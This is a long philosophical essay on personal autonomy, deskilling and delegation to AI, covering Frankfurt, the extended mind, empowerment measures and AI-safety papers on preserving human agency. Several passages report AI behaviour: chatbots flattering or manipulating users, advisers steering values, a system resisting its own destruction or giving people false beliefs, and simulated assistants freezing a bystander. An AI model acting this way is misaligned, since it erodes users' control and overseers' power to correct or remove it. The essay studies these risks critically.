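The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sets out two objections, one of which is that it is unclear what it means to endorse a desire. If it only means admitting that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can endorse the desire for a drug. If it means approving of the desire, requiring it is too strict, since an impatient man who dislikes his impatience is still acting as himself when he interrupts.

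The other objection is that the account leads to an infinite regress. If a desire is mine because I have a second-order desire in its favour, something has to make that second-order desire mine too. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same problem. A manipulator or an oppressive upbringing could also have produced the desires at every level.

Frankfurt first replied that the regress stops when a person makes a decisive commitment. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later said that it stops when she is satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. Other philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, look instead at how she came to have the desire. Bernard Berofsky identifies autonomy with a set of abilities, chiefly the ability to respond to reasons, rather than with endorsement.

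Satisfaction stops the regress, but it is a poor test for people who consult a chatbot because they feel restless. Suppose the woman feels guilty about the birthday lunch, and the chatbot assures her that she did nothing wrong. Her restlessness goes away, so by Frankfurt's later test she is more autonomous. Christman and Mele can object to how she became satisfied, but then they have to say which histories are objectionable. They cannot exclude every influence a person did not choose, because nobody chooses their upbringing.

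### Autonomy and other people

Some feminist philosophers used to distrust the idea of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a self-made man who needed nobody. Others have since reworked it as relational autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides into two kinds. On causal accounts, people become autonomous through their relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and bad relationships can stunt their autonomy. On constitutive accounts, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, thinks an autonomous person must have real power over the important choices in her life, so even a contented slave lacks autonomy.

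In assessing an AI system, Frankfurt would ask only about the user's state of mind, while Oshana would also ask who controls the system and whether the user can do without it. If a woman's bank, employer and doctor all stopped dealing with anyone who did not use an AI agent, she would have less power over her life, no matter how carefully she reflected.

But if the conditions for autonomy are so demanding that few people meet them, others could use this as an excuse to interfere, because people's autonomy is one of the main reasons for leaving them alone. The encyclopedia's general entry on autonomy therefore separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. Most worries about chatbots concern ideal autonomy. For example, a man who asks a chatbot every evening what to cook is still entitled to run his own life.

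### Situational disempowerment

Researchers who want to find failures of self-government in real conversations need a definition they can apply to a transcript. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, developed one in order to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
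2. her value judgements are inauthentic to her values;
3. her actions, or actions taken on her behalf, are misaligned with her values.

A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. By "values" they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. They call the condition situational because it does not depend on how much freedom or money someone has. A millionaire who is deceived about her circumstances may be disempowered, while a prisoner who understands his and acts on his values may not be.

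Sharma and colleagues illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or she might have the facts right, but the assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, to accept that economic needs should outweigh the environment. Or she might understand the forest's importance and want to protect it but, being short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, which then fails to express her position. The first two could also happen in reverse, if the assistant exaggerated the forest's value or pressured her to favour protecting it.

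In the last case she is still able to write a comment of her own. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can be disempowered without losing any capacity. They also think people can lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Losing a skill disempowers her only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values.

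They take a similar view of deference. Children properly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. A patient relies on her doctor for treatment and for her understanding of her illness, which creates a potential for disempowerment. Whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her best interests.

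The definition counts any false belief, so even a misprint in an encyclopedia disempowers its readers a little. But it covers only how things turn out for a person. If an assistant always gives a woman true information, reflects her values and acts on them correctly, she is fully empowered by this definition, even if after many years she can no longer check any of it. Sharma and colleagues say they are concerned with outcomes and not capacities, but in discussing people whose circumstances do not suit them, they write that what matters is the capacity to sense, evaluate and respond. If they mean that, the woman has lost something important. They allow that small distortions can compound over the years, as when people "lose themselves" in a relationship, but the definition is still better suited to judging a single conversation than to detecting a slow decline.

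### Which skills must people keep?

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that the only skills and capacities people should avoid losing are those on which individual or collective autonomy depends. It includes among these the general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills communities need for democratic decision-making, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. The proposal is meant to explain why it seems harmless to leave the floors to a robot or sums to a calculator, but a mistake to let a language model choose whom one dates or write one's first academic essay.

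The four arguments for the proposal appeal to the danger of unhealthy dependence, the possibility of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy, and the right to an open future. Philosophers usually attribute this last right to children, whose parents and teachers should not close off options before the children are old enough to choose. This right helps explain why the first essay matters more than the fiftieth.

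The possibility of an electromagnetic pulse is a weaker argument for this list. If a pulse destroyed every computer, people would badly need to know how to grow food and find their way, and neither skill is on the list. It is also odd to include capacities that AI cannot simulate, because nobody could hand these over to a machine, although people might accept a poor imitation. Chatbots already give moral advice, and people would have the same reason to keep their own moral judgement even if that advice were excellent.

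The remaining view is a reasonable minimum. It requires less of people than Ferdman does, since she would also want them to keep their creativity for its own sake. It protects Vallor's craft skills only if somebody's autonomy depends on them. A perfectionist will think it leaves out much of what makes life good. A defender could reply that people who can still govern themselves can decide whether to learn a craft.

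### Telling which values are authentic

This view assumes that a person has values of her own and that she or somebody else can tell what they are. Sharma and colleagues believe that people have to discover their values for themselves, and they take regret as a sign that someone has acted against those values. For example, a user might return to a chatbot and say she should have listened to her gut. But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly, and a gut feeling may be a prejudice. Someone whose values have changed completely under another's influence will feel no regret. Sharma and colleagues accept that the absence of regret proves little.

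Behaviour is no better a guide to what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI systems should start out uncertain about people's values and learn them mainly from what people do. Cosmos Institute objects that earlier systems' recommendations have already shaped what people do, so a new system would partly be learning from those effects. Behaviour also reflects who people have been, which may differ from who they are trying to become.

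Introspection can fail too. The philosopher Jon Elster described a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that it never wanted them. The change is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what it cannot have. Similarly, a man who has forgotten how to write a difficult letter may sincerely say that he never cared about writing his own letters.

If Taylor is right that standards of worth do not depend on our desires, a value can be both authentic and bad. A cruel man who acts on his cruelty meets all three conditions for empowerment, as long as he has his facts right. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations with malicious users from their analysis, reasoning that a chatbot should not empower people to do harm. That is sensible, but it means they must want to protect something besides self-government.

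No test settles whether a value is a person's own, but people can still gather evidence. The woman might pick up from a chatbot at midnight the idea that grown children owe their parents nothing. If she no longer believes it at breakfast, or drops it once she remembers where she got it, it was probably never hers. If she still believes it after a week and an argument with a friend who disagrees, she has better reason to call it her own. Such checks are better at exposing borrowed values than at proving a value authentic, which is enough for most purposes.

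### When influence becomes manipulation

Self-government requires independence from manipulation but cannot require independence from all influence. Williams compares technology to a ship's rudder, which cannot be neutral because even holding it straight keeps the ship on some course. He even says that media design manipulates people all the time.

His example is an experiment that Facebook and Cornell University researchers published in 2014. For a week, they reduced the number of either positive or negative posts in the news feeds of about 700,000 users. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly fewer negative words in their own, and people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words. Many commentators were outraged, but Williams thought they had missed an opportunity, because Facebook was finally measuring how its design affected people's emotions, and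 the public could have demanded that it use this knowledge to benefit users.

He is right about the opportunity, but if all design is manipulation, calling something manipulative no longer identifies a wrong. The users did not know about the experiment, but secrecy alone does not make an influence manipulative, since friends who plan a surprise party are also secretive. Manipulation need not be harmful either, because a son can manipulate his father into seeing a doctor. Cosmos Institute focuses on whether an influence bypasses reflection. It criticises nudges, which steer people by the way choices are presented, because they make people less likely to deliberate, even though they leave them free to choose otherwise. This test comes closer but is still too broad, because a warm smile also bypasses reflection.

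A better test is whether the person would object to being influenced in that way once she understood it. Suppose the chatbot opens with "This sounds really unfair", and the woman learns that it would have told her brother the same thing if he had pasted in her message. The line would no longer sway her, and she would probably feel manipulated. A slot machine pays out at random intervals because unpredictable rewards keep people playing, and Williams points out that many apps work in the same way. Users who know this may still feel compelled to continue, but many of them, like Frankfurt's addict, wish they did not. By contrast, few people would object to learning that a canteen had put the salad at eye level.

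The test has limits. If an influence has already changed someone, they may no longer object to it. A person might also accept each of a hundred small nudges but object to a life made up of them. This is the institute's main worry about AI systems that continuously adapt to each user.

This effect can occur without anyone intending it. Human manipulators usually know what they are doing, whereas a chatbot trained on users' approval may flatter them even though its developers wanted it to be honest. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but it makes little difference to the woman's control over her own reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore have good reason to count the misleading comment on the forest as disempowering, whether it resulted from error or manipulation.

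### Choosing to defer for good

The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She buys the clothes he prefers, entertains his guests and moves to another city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. We can easily imagine someone who happily defers to an AI assistant in the same way.

By Frankfurt's standard, the wife seems to be autonomous, because she wholeheartedly wants to defer. Many feminist philosophers find this hard to accept. Oshana can deny that the wife is autonomous, on the grounds that she has no real power over her own life. But that would mean nobody can autonomously choose to live under another's authority, so convents and strict religious communities would be unfree by definition.

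Andrea Westlund takes a middle position, that a person may defer autonomously if she can answer other people's questions about why she defers. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who veil in public and live in relative seclusion. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement, and they can also say what they gain by it, such as their standing among other Muslim women. They seem to meet Westlund's condition, while the wife in Hill's example may not, because she has so few views of her own to draw on.

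People also cannot hand over all of their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* observes that even a person who follows someone else's commands has to rely on her own judgement that she should follow them. The man with the assistant makes that judgement whenever he follows its suggestions, though after a few years he may make it without thinking.

The man may choose autonomously to defer and then live the next twenty years without autonomy, just as a smoker who cannot stop may be autonomous in general but not about cigarettes. Mill argued along these lines that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because respect for a person's choices cannot justify a choice that ends his power to make any more.

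A man who follows an AI assistant's advice is far from enslaved, because he can cancel his subscription. But to use that freedom, he would have to notice that the advice no longer suited him and have some idea of what he would prefer. After twenty years of deferring to the assistant, he might be unable to do either, whereas a nun, who can also leave her convent, probably remembers what she wanted before she entered.

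## The view that handing work to AI gives people more agency

The man who defers to an assistant for twenty years is unusual. A woman who lets software do her accounts usually has something she would rather do, and the software gives her time for it. We don't usually think a carpenter lacks agency because he needs a saw to cut a plank. Similarly, if agency is the ability to set aims and act to reach them, a tool that helps the woman reach more of her aims has increased her agency, even if she can now do less without it.

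### Otto's notebook

The boldest version of this view holds that some tools become part of their users' minds. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. They cite an estimate that players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape 90 degrees in their imagination, but about 300 to do it with a button, including the time needed to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of their thinking. They argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

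They then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

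Four features of Otto's case support this conclusion:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information from it easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

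One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga still has her beliefs when she is asleep and cannot use her memory, or drunk and may not be able to rely on it. In their view, it is enough that the information is usually there when needed. They accept that a person who loses such a tool can do less, but point out that the same is true of someone who loses part of her brain. If they are right, testing people without their chatbots is like testing them after an injury, and reveals little about what they can do now.

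### Whether a chatbot could be part of the mind

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of a person's mind unless that person was unusually reliant on it, skilled at using it and trusting of it. Many chatbot users now fit that description. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says he expects people to "routinely extend" their minds with personalised AI.

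But a chatbot does not satisfy the third and fourth conditions very well. Otto can accept his notebook's entries automatically because he wrote them, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never considered. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the main mistake people make when working with AI, and concludes that someone using a language model well is consulting it rather than extending her mind. It instead uses the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require automatic acceptance. Unlike notebooks, these tools adapt to their users and can do a great deal themselves. As a result, the user's own ability may waste away, she may become dependent on the tool, and someone may use it to manipulate her.

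According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has responded to generative AI by recommending "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits meant to ensure that delegating thinking improves people's own thinking instead of degrading it. The advice is sensible, but the more carefully people check a chatbot, the less it works as a memory like Otto's notebook, which he simply reads and believes. Checking also takes judgement, which critics expect heavy delegation to weaken.

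The case for delegation does not have to rest on the extended mind thesis. A shopkeeper's accountant is not part of her mind, but hiring him may still leave her freer to run her shop. Supporters need to show only that delegation helps people do more of what they want to do.

### From writing to logarithm tables

People have long worried about delegation. Plato's *Phaedrus* contains two complaints about writing that could also apply to ChatGPT. In the dialogue, the god Theuth offers the art of writing to Thamus, a king of Egypt. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks and stop exercising their memories. He also fears that they will seem wise without being so.

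Thamus had a point that writing weakens memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain a trained reciter's memory. Writing lets people compare long arguments, correct them and pass them on to strangers. Clark and Chalmers mention philosophers who think best by writing, people who multiply large numbers on paper, and navigators who use slide rules. Most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables, as Yao (2026) notes in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, and it would be odd to pity them for that.

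This history is a good argument against the view that losing a skill is always bad, but it is less useful for predicting what AI will do. The people who now judge that writing was worth the loss grew up with it and never had a reciter's memory, so they are not impartial. Earlier tools also left more to their users. A logarithm table gives an engineer a number, but she has to know which number she needs and what to do with it. A chatbot can suggest both.

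One part of Plato's complaint, though, applies less to chatbots than to books. Socrates also objects that written words can only repeat themselves when questioned, whereas a student can ask a chatbot to explain a sentence again or argue the other side. There may also be a limit to how much ability people can lose. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think offloading may erode particular skills, but note that basic cognitive abilities appear resistant to substantial change.

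### People who could not do the task before

The case for delegating work to AI is strongest when a person would otherwise not do the task at all. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach to define when an AI system assists someone. They treat a person's freedom as the set of lives open to her, given her resources, characteristics and society. Judged by her own considered values, some of these lives are the best available, meaning that no other available life is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A system assists her if it leaves her with options at least as good as each of these best lives and better than at least one. It can also assist her by improving her access to basic capabilities, especially by raising her above the minimum to which everyone is entitled.

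A smart speaker that lets people play music without picking up their phones gives them a new option, but for many it makes no difference to how well they can live. London and Heidari contrast this with an older person in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it hard to plan meals and buys the same groceries twice. A system that helped her plan, shop and cook could let her stay independent and keep inviting friends to dinner. London and Heidari also mention small business owners who cannot afford custom software but could build web pages by describing what they want in plain language.

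Delegation can even strengthen self-control. Someone who knows he sends regrettable messages when drunk can install software beforehand to block them. He hands that decision to the software so that his conduct will fit his own values.

London and Heidari's examples are illustrations rather than trial results. Some users tell interviewers that AI has increased their agency, but they could be mistaken. London and Heidari deliberately consider a person's freedom only at the time she uses the system, so their test, like Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, can miss a slow decline. This matters little for the older person with declining memory but much more for a fifteen-year-old boy who has never planned anything.

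### A break-even example

Delegating work to AI may be worthwhile even if people lose skill. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 90% of difficult cases right. After years of using AI, she would get only 60% right without it, but she gets 97% right with it. If the AI is available for a fraction *a* of her cases, her overall success rate is 97*a* + 60(1 − *a*). Setting this equal to 90 gives *a* = 30/37, so delegation gives better results if the AI is available for more than about 81% of her cases.

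The table compares her with a bookkeeper who never uses AI and with one who uses it but practises enough to keep her original skill.

| AI available | Never uses AI | Uses AI and loses skill | Uses AI and keeps skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| 81% | 90% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

When the AI is available 95% of the time, the bookkeeper whose unaided performance has dropped from 90% to 60% still does better overall than the one who never used it. Keeping her skill would improve her results by only 1.5 percentage points. That might not justify hours of practice for a bookkeeper, though it probably would for a surgeon.

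The calculation assumes that she still gets 97% right with the AI after her own skill has declined, which ignores any loss in her ability to check its work. Suppose the AI alone gets 90% right, and she used to reach 97% by catching seven of its ten errors in every hundred cases. If she now catches only two, she gets 92% right with the AI, and the AI has to be available about 94% of the time for delegation to break even. If she catches none, delegation can never give better results than she originally got on her own. Better AI would weaken this objection. If the AI got 99% right by itself, delegation would break even at about 77% availability, whether or not she could check its work.

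The calculation also leaves out the value of doing the task oneself, and a better AI would not fix that. The omission would matter for a eulogy, though it hardly matters for bookkeeping.

### Danaher's case for less work

If people can safely delegate their jobs, they might not need jobs at all. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes this possibility. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always appreciate, and that we should hasten its end. In a podcast interview, he defines work as performing skills in return for an economic reward (Carroll, 2020). On that definition, people in a world without work could still garden, teach or make furniture, but they wouldn't have to do it for a living.

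Danaher accepts that new jobs have usually replaced old ones and thinks the outcome will depend partly on social choices, but he doubts that enough new jobs will always appear. His evidence includes research on the United States between 1990 and 2007, in which each robot a company used displaced three to six workers. Because this research concerned robots, it is weak evidence about chatbots.

Danaher only partly agrees with those who favour delegation, because he thinks that automating life in general threatens human flourishing. He fears that technology will block achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and undermine their autonomy. It could also turn them into "moral patients", who passively receive wellbeing instead of bringing about change. As a remedy, he considers merging people with machines to make cyborgs, but he finds this riskier and less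 attractive than it first appears. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which, according to his publisher's summary, people would invent and play games and explore virtual worlds.

Games suit his purpose because a player gains nothing by having a machine play for her. A perfectionist could agree, since a difficult game exercises planning and perseverance much as climbing a mountain does. But games don't provide everything people get from being useful. A nurse who gives up a job she finds exhausting may be glad of the rest but still miss being needed by her patients.

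People also benefit from the time that automation saves only if they get to keep it. A shopkeeper who finishes her accounts an hour early can go home, but an employee who writes a report in half the time may be given another. Even if the employee keeps the time, she may spend it on an app designed to hold her attention, which is one of Danaher's own worries. Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that adults are entitled to waste their time, and someone who works every waking hour has no chance to use hers well either. But saving time increases a person's agency only if she has some control over what happens to it.

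### Who controls the notebook

Otto owns his notebook, and nobody makes money from what he reads in it, whereas an AI assistant usually belongs to a company that can change how it answers, raise its price or withdraw it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook. A routine software update to an AI assistant could have much the same effect as slipping information into the notebook.

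London and Heidari argue that relying on a system for something important makes any fault in it serious and gives its supplier power. If job advertisements move to a few online services, for example, the firms that run them can demand private information from anyone looking for work. In the worst case, which London and Heidari call domination, a supplier has enough power over someone's information or circumstances to make her choose what it wants, whatever her own values.

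The supplier can decide whether the AI is available, which the break-even example treats as a matter of luck. When the bookkeeper got 90% of cases right alone, she could refuse a large price rise, but at 60% she may have to pay it. Her unaided skill gives her bargaining power even when she never uses it, and the table does not include that value.

Supporters can reply that people already depend on farmers, doctors and power companies, and that competition and law can restrain suppliers. They can also draw on the idea of the extended mind, from which Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the restrictions that AI companies place on their products, and argues that for some users these are interventions in their thinking.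 It also argues that even if an AI system only supports a person's reasoning, a company needs a proportionate justification for systematically disrupting it. This is a good reason to give users rights against suppliers, but those rights have to work in practice before it is safe for people to become dependent.

### The charge of defending old routines

Supporters of delegation sometimes suspect that people who want to preserve human capacities are really defending the routines they grew up with. Yao, who wants to preserve capacities, sees a real danger of doing this. Making every student do every step unaided can penalise those who are disabled or working in a second language, and making employees keep up manual routines can waste their time and reinforce hierarchy. Yao proposes asking whether a practice gives people a real opportunity to use a capacity that matters. If so, institutions should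 redesign it so that everyone can take part; otherwise, AI should take over the burden.

To find out which human capacities matter, Yao imagines an AI system that performs any specified task perfectly. People would still need to choose its goals, give reasons for relying on its results, challenge those results, refuse to use it and take part in shared practices. For example, a city could use a perfectly accurate model to learn how to speed up traffic or make streets safer for pedestrians, but the model's accuracy alone would not determine which goal the city should prefer.

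Yao reaches this conclusion partly by assuming that the system has no authority to choose goals. If a machine chose people's goals as well, supporters of delegation could not call that a gain in agency, because setting one's own aims is part of what agency means. Someone could still argue that a wise enough machine should choose them, and that might even give people better lives.

Yao does not expect everyone to have all of these abilities. People already rely on pilots and translators, and they can delegate safely as long as they can get an explanation they understand, raise objections, and turn to someone with independent judgement. The gains may still be uneven. A lawyer who drafts documents with AI can work faster and still spot mistakes, while her client gets smoother service but understands less about the choices she makes for him.

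## The view that human control over the future needs its own protection

A bookkeeper may do better by relying on AI for nearly every case, and a lawyer's client may lose little by letting software draft his contract. But after enough sensible decisions like these, people might have little say over their future. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, regard this loss of control as a harm in its own right. They think of agency as power over the future, which people have when several worthwhile futures are open to them and their own choices determine which one comes about.

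Someone could lose this power while keeping all her skills and without anyone deceiving her. On this view, she could lose it even to an AI system that did only what she intended.

### Why obedient AI might not be safe

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue for this as follows:

1. Many safety researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, and treat those intentions as facts that the system has to discover. But biology, upbringing and other people shape a person's intentions, and so does any AI system that advises her.
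2. People cannot reliably detect this influence, because a goal that came from elsewhere can feel just like their own.
3. An AI system can therefore win approval either by solving people's problems or by making people easier to please. Simple, predictable wishes take less work to satisfy, so a capable system will tend to encourage them, even if nobody built it to deceive people or seek power.
4. Wellbeing requires agency, which means having several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve them.
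5. Developers should therefore make preserving agency a separate goal, with a penalty for losses so heavy that economic gains might never outweigh it.

One reply is that people already want to stay in control, so a system that properly understood their intentions would protect that too. Mitelut and colleagues expected this reply and argue that if staying in control is only one wish among many, the system can trade it for others or gradually weaken it. A separate goal would remain even if people stopped asking for it. This is a good reason to keep the goal separate, but it doesn't show that obedient systems will reduce people's agency, which is the third step.

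Mitelut and colleagues rely on a simulation for that. A person chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random events change how much she values each option, she keeps using all four over 10,000 rounds. The researchers then add a truthful AI adviser that knows her values and recommends whichever option looks best. Its advice also raises the value she places on that option, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. She ends up choosing the same option nearly every time.

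Even a nudge this small can matter, as rough arithmetic shows. Over 10,000 rounds, random changes partly cancel out and typically add up to about 100 single changes, the square root of 10,000. The same number of nudges in one direction adds up to 50 single changes, because none of them cancel. The adviser also keeps recommending whatever its earlier advice has made more attractive. Limiting how far it could change her values preserved her options, though the researchers call this result trivial.

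The simulation shows that the process is possible, but not likely. Real people get bored and have friends who disagree with their chatbots. The simulated person also collected more reward with the adviser than without it, so a hedonist could say she was better off. To call the result a loss, Mitelut and colleagues need their fourth step, the claim that wellbeing requires agency.

Their penalty formula also has a flaw. It adds up the values of the goals open to a person, after multiplying the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. Suppose three goals are worth 4 points each, and an action would raise one to 10 but cut another to 1. With a penalty factor of −5, the total would fall from 12 to 9, so the system would avoid the action. But if the action destroyed the second goal completely, the penalty would be −5 × 0, which is 0, and the total would rise to 14, so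 the system would take the action. Basing the penalty on the size of the drop would fix this.

Mitelut and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate how each action affects everyone's future goals, so they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They also want AI systems, rather than people, to do more and more of the checking, because people will not be able to foresee the effects of very capable systems' actions. This is awkward for a view about human control, because people would have to trust AI systems to assess how much control people still had.

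### Measuring power over the future in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a more general measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. Imagine an observer who can see how things turned out but not what the person did. The more the observer could work out about her actions from the outcome, the more difference her actions made. Mutual information expresses this as a number of bits, and empowerment is the highest value it can reach across all the ways she might choose among her possible plans:

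*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* is her plan of action and *S* is the resulting state of the world. *H*(*S*) is the observer's uncertainty about the outcome, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew her plan. In a deterministic world, each plan has one certain result, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about.

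Suppose a woman has three free yes-or-no choices about her weekend: whether to visit her father, whether to go to a concert and whether to invite her brother to lunch. She can choose among 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weekends, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an assistant buys the concert ticket without asking, four weekends remain and she has 2 bits. If it instead finds a cheap train that lets her also choose whether to take a trip to the coast, she has 16 possible weekends and 4 bits.

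Her score drops to 2 bits even if the assistant buys exactly the ticket she would have bought. The measure therefore distinguishes getting what one wants from having the power to decide it, as Mitelut and colleagues wanted. Her score also falls when her choices take effect less reliably. If her answer about the concert took effect only 90% of the time, and the opposite happened otherwise, that choice would be worth about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

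### Training an assistant to stop

An assistant can try to raise a person's empowerment without knowing what she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train assistants that suggest code. Its method, Empower, takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the following text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant therefore learns to complete the routine parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

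Eighteen people tried Empower and an ordinary assistant on programming problems without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower.

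This is encouraging evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time. But Ellis and colleagues did not test whether users understood their programs better or had more control over what they built. The threshold was also much looser than in the team's simulations. By their formula, a stretch of code needed a probability of only about 6% under the model to qualify, compared with 80% in the simulations. Predictable text can also be important. An apology is often easy to predict, but the woman whose brother sent her an angry message may still need to write it herself.

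Ellis and colleagues also simplified the measure. The maximum in the formula is very hard to compute, so they used the mutual information between a person's usual actions and what follows. If a woman visits her father every Sunday, this version doesn't count her freedom to stay at home. An assistant that strictly maximised it could raise her score by making her less dependable.

### Options that people can use

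Empowerment in its original form also doesn't measure whether a person understands her options or wants them. Choosing between two napkin colours counts for one bit, the same as deciding whether to marry. A system that maximises empowerment could therefore overwhelm her with trivial choices.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure based on goals. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates how likely she is to achieve it, given how people really behave, including their mistakes. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. The woman with eight possible weekends still has 3 bits if she can be sure of getting whichever she wants. If the choice confuses her so much that she gets the one she wants only half the time, she has log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit.

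Heitzig and Potham say that a system using this measure would not overwhelm people. Their formula for the best number of options is (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably a person picks what she wants and ζ is the power to which the system raises each probability. With β = 3 and their preferred ζ = 2, the formula gives about 19 options. But by their own model of choice, she would then pick the one she wanted only about 53% of the time. Setting ζ to 3 would give her 9 or 10 options and a success rate of about 70%, which seems more helpful.

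Their measure still gives every possible goal equal weight, because they don't want to rely on guesses about what a person wants. They suggest that a system could instead weight goals by what it learns about her. That would deal with the napkin problem, but the system would again depend on wishes it may have helped to form.

### Sleep, promises and the off switch

A system that strictly maximised a person's options would also keep her awake if it planned only a few hours ahead, because she can bring about almost nothing while asleep. If it planned a week ahead, it would let her sleep, because exhaustion would take away more of her options than sleep does.

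Promises are more difficult, because people who marry, take religious vows or sign a thirty-year mortgage close off some futures on purpose. A system that stopped them in order to protect their options would remove an option they wanted. Heitzig and Potham solve part of this problem by counting a goal only to the extent that a person can achieve it. Their system might ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, but it would eventually obey, because a person who can never commit herself cannot achieve any goal that requires commitment. In their example, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the system asks for confirmation once.

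A simpler fix would be to limit what AI systems may do to people's options while leaving people free to give up their own. But someone would still have to determine whether a person made a vow freely or an AI system talked her into it, and Mitelut and colleagues doubt that she could always tell.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also counts what people can do with the system's help, so it gives the system no reason to keep people from depending on it. They suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, much as the bookkeeper has a reason to keep her skill if her AI might be unavailable. They also suggest that the system favour high-scoring actions but not always choose the highest-scoring one, because any score will leave out some aspects of power.

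Some bad incentives would remain. The system would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also give them false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased people's total measured power. But people who cannot get rid of a system have lost an important kind of control over their future, even if it helps them achieve many other goals. This is a good reason to protect some powers with fixed rules instead of counting them toward the total.

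### When helping one person limits another

Even a perfect measure of one person's options would leave out everyone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes around a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. In 27% to 96% of layouts, across four versions of the assistant and two training objectives, the bystander had less empowerment than it did beside an assistant acting at random.

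The definition counts any reduction, however small, so rates near 50% are weak evidence of harm. The highest and lowest rates are more informative because they came from assistants with the same powers, which included freezing the bystander for three steps. Assistants trained to work out the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, often by freezing it when it came near the user, compared with 27% for assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment. In another version, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

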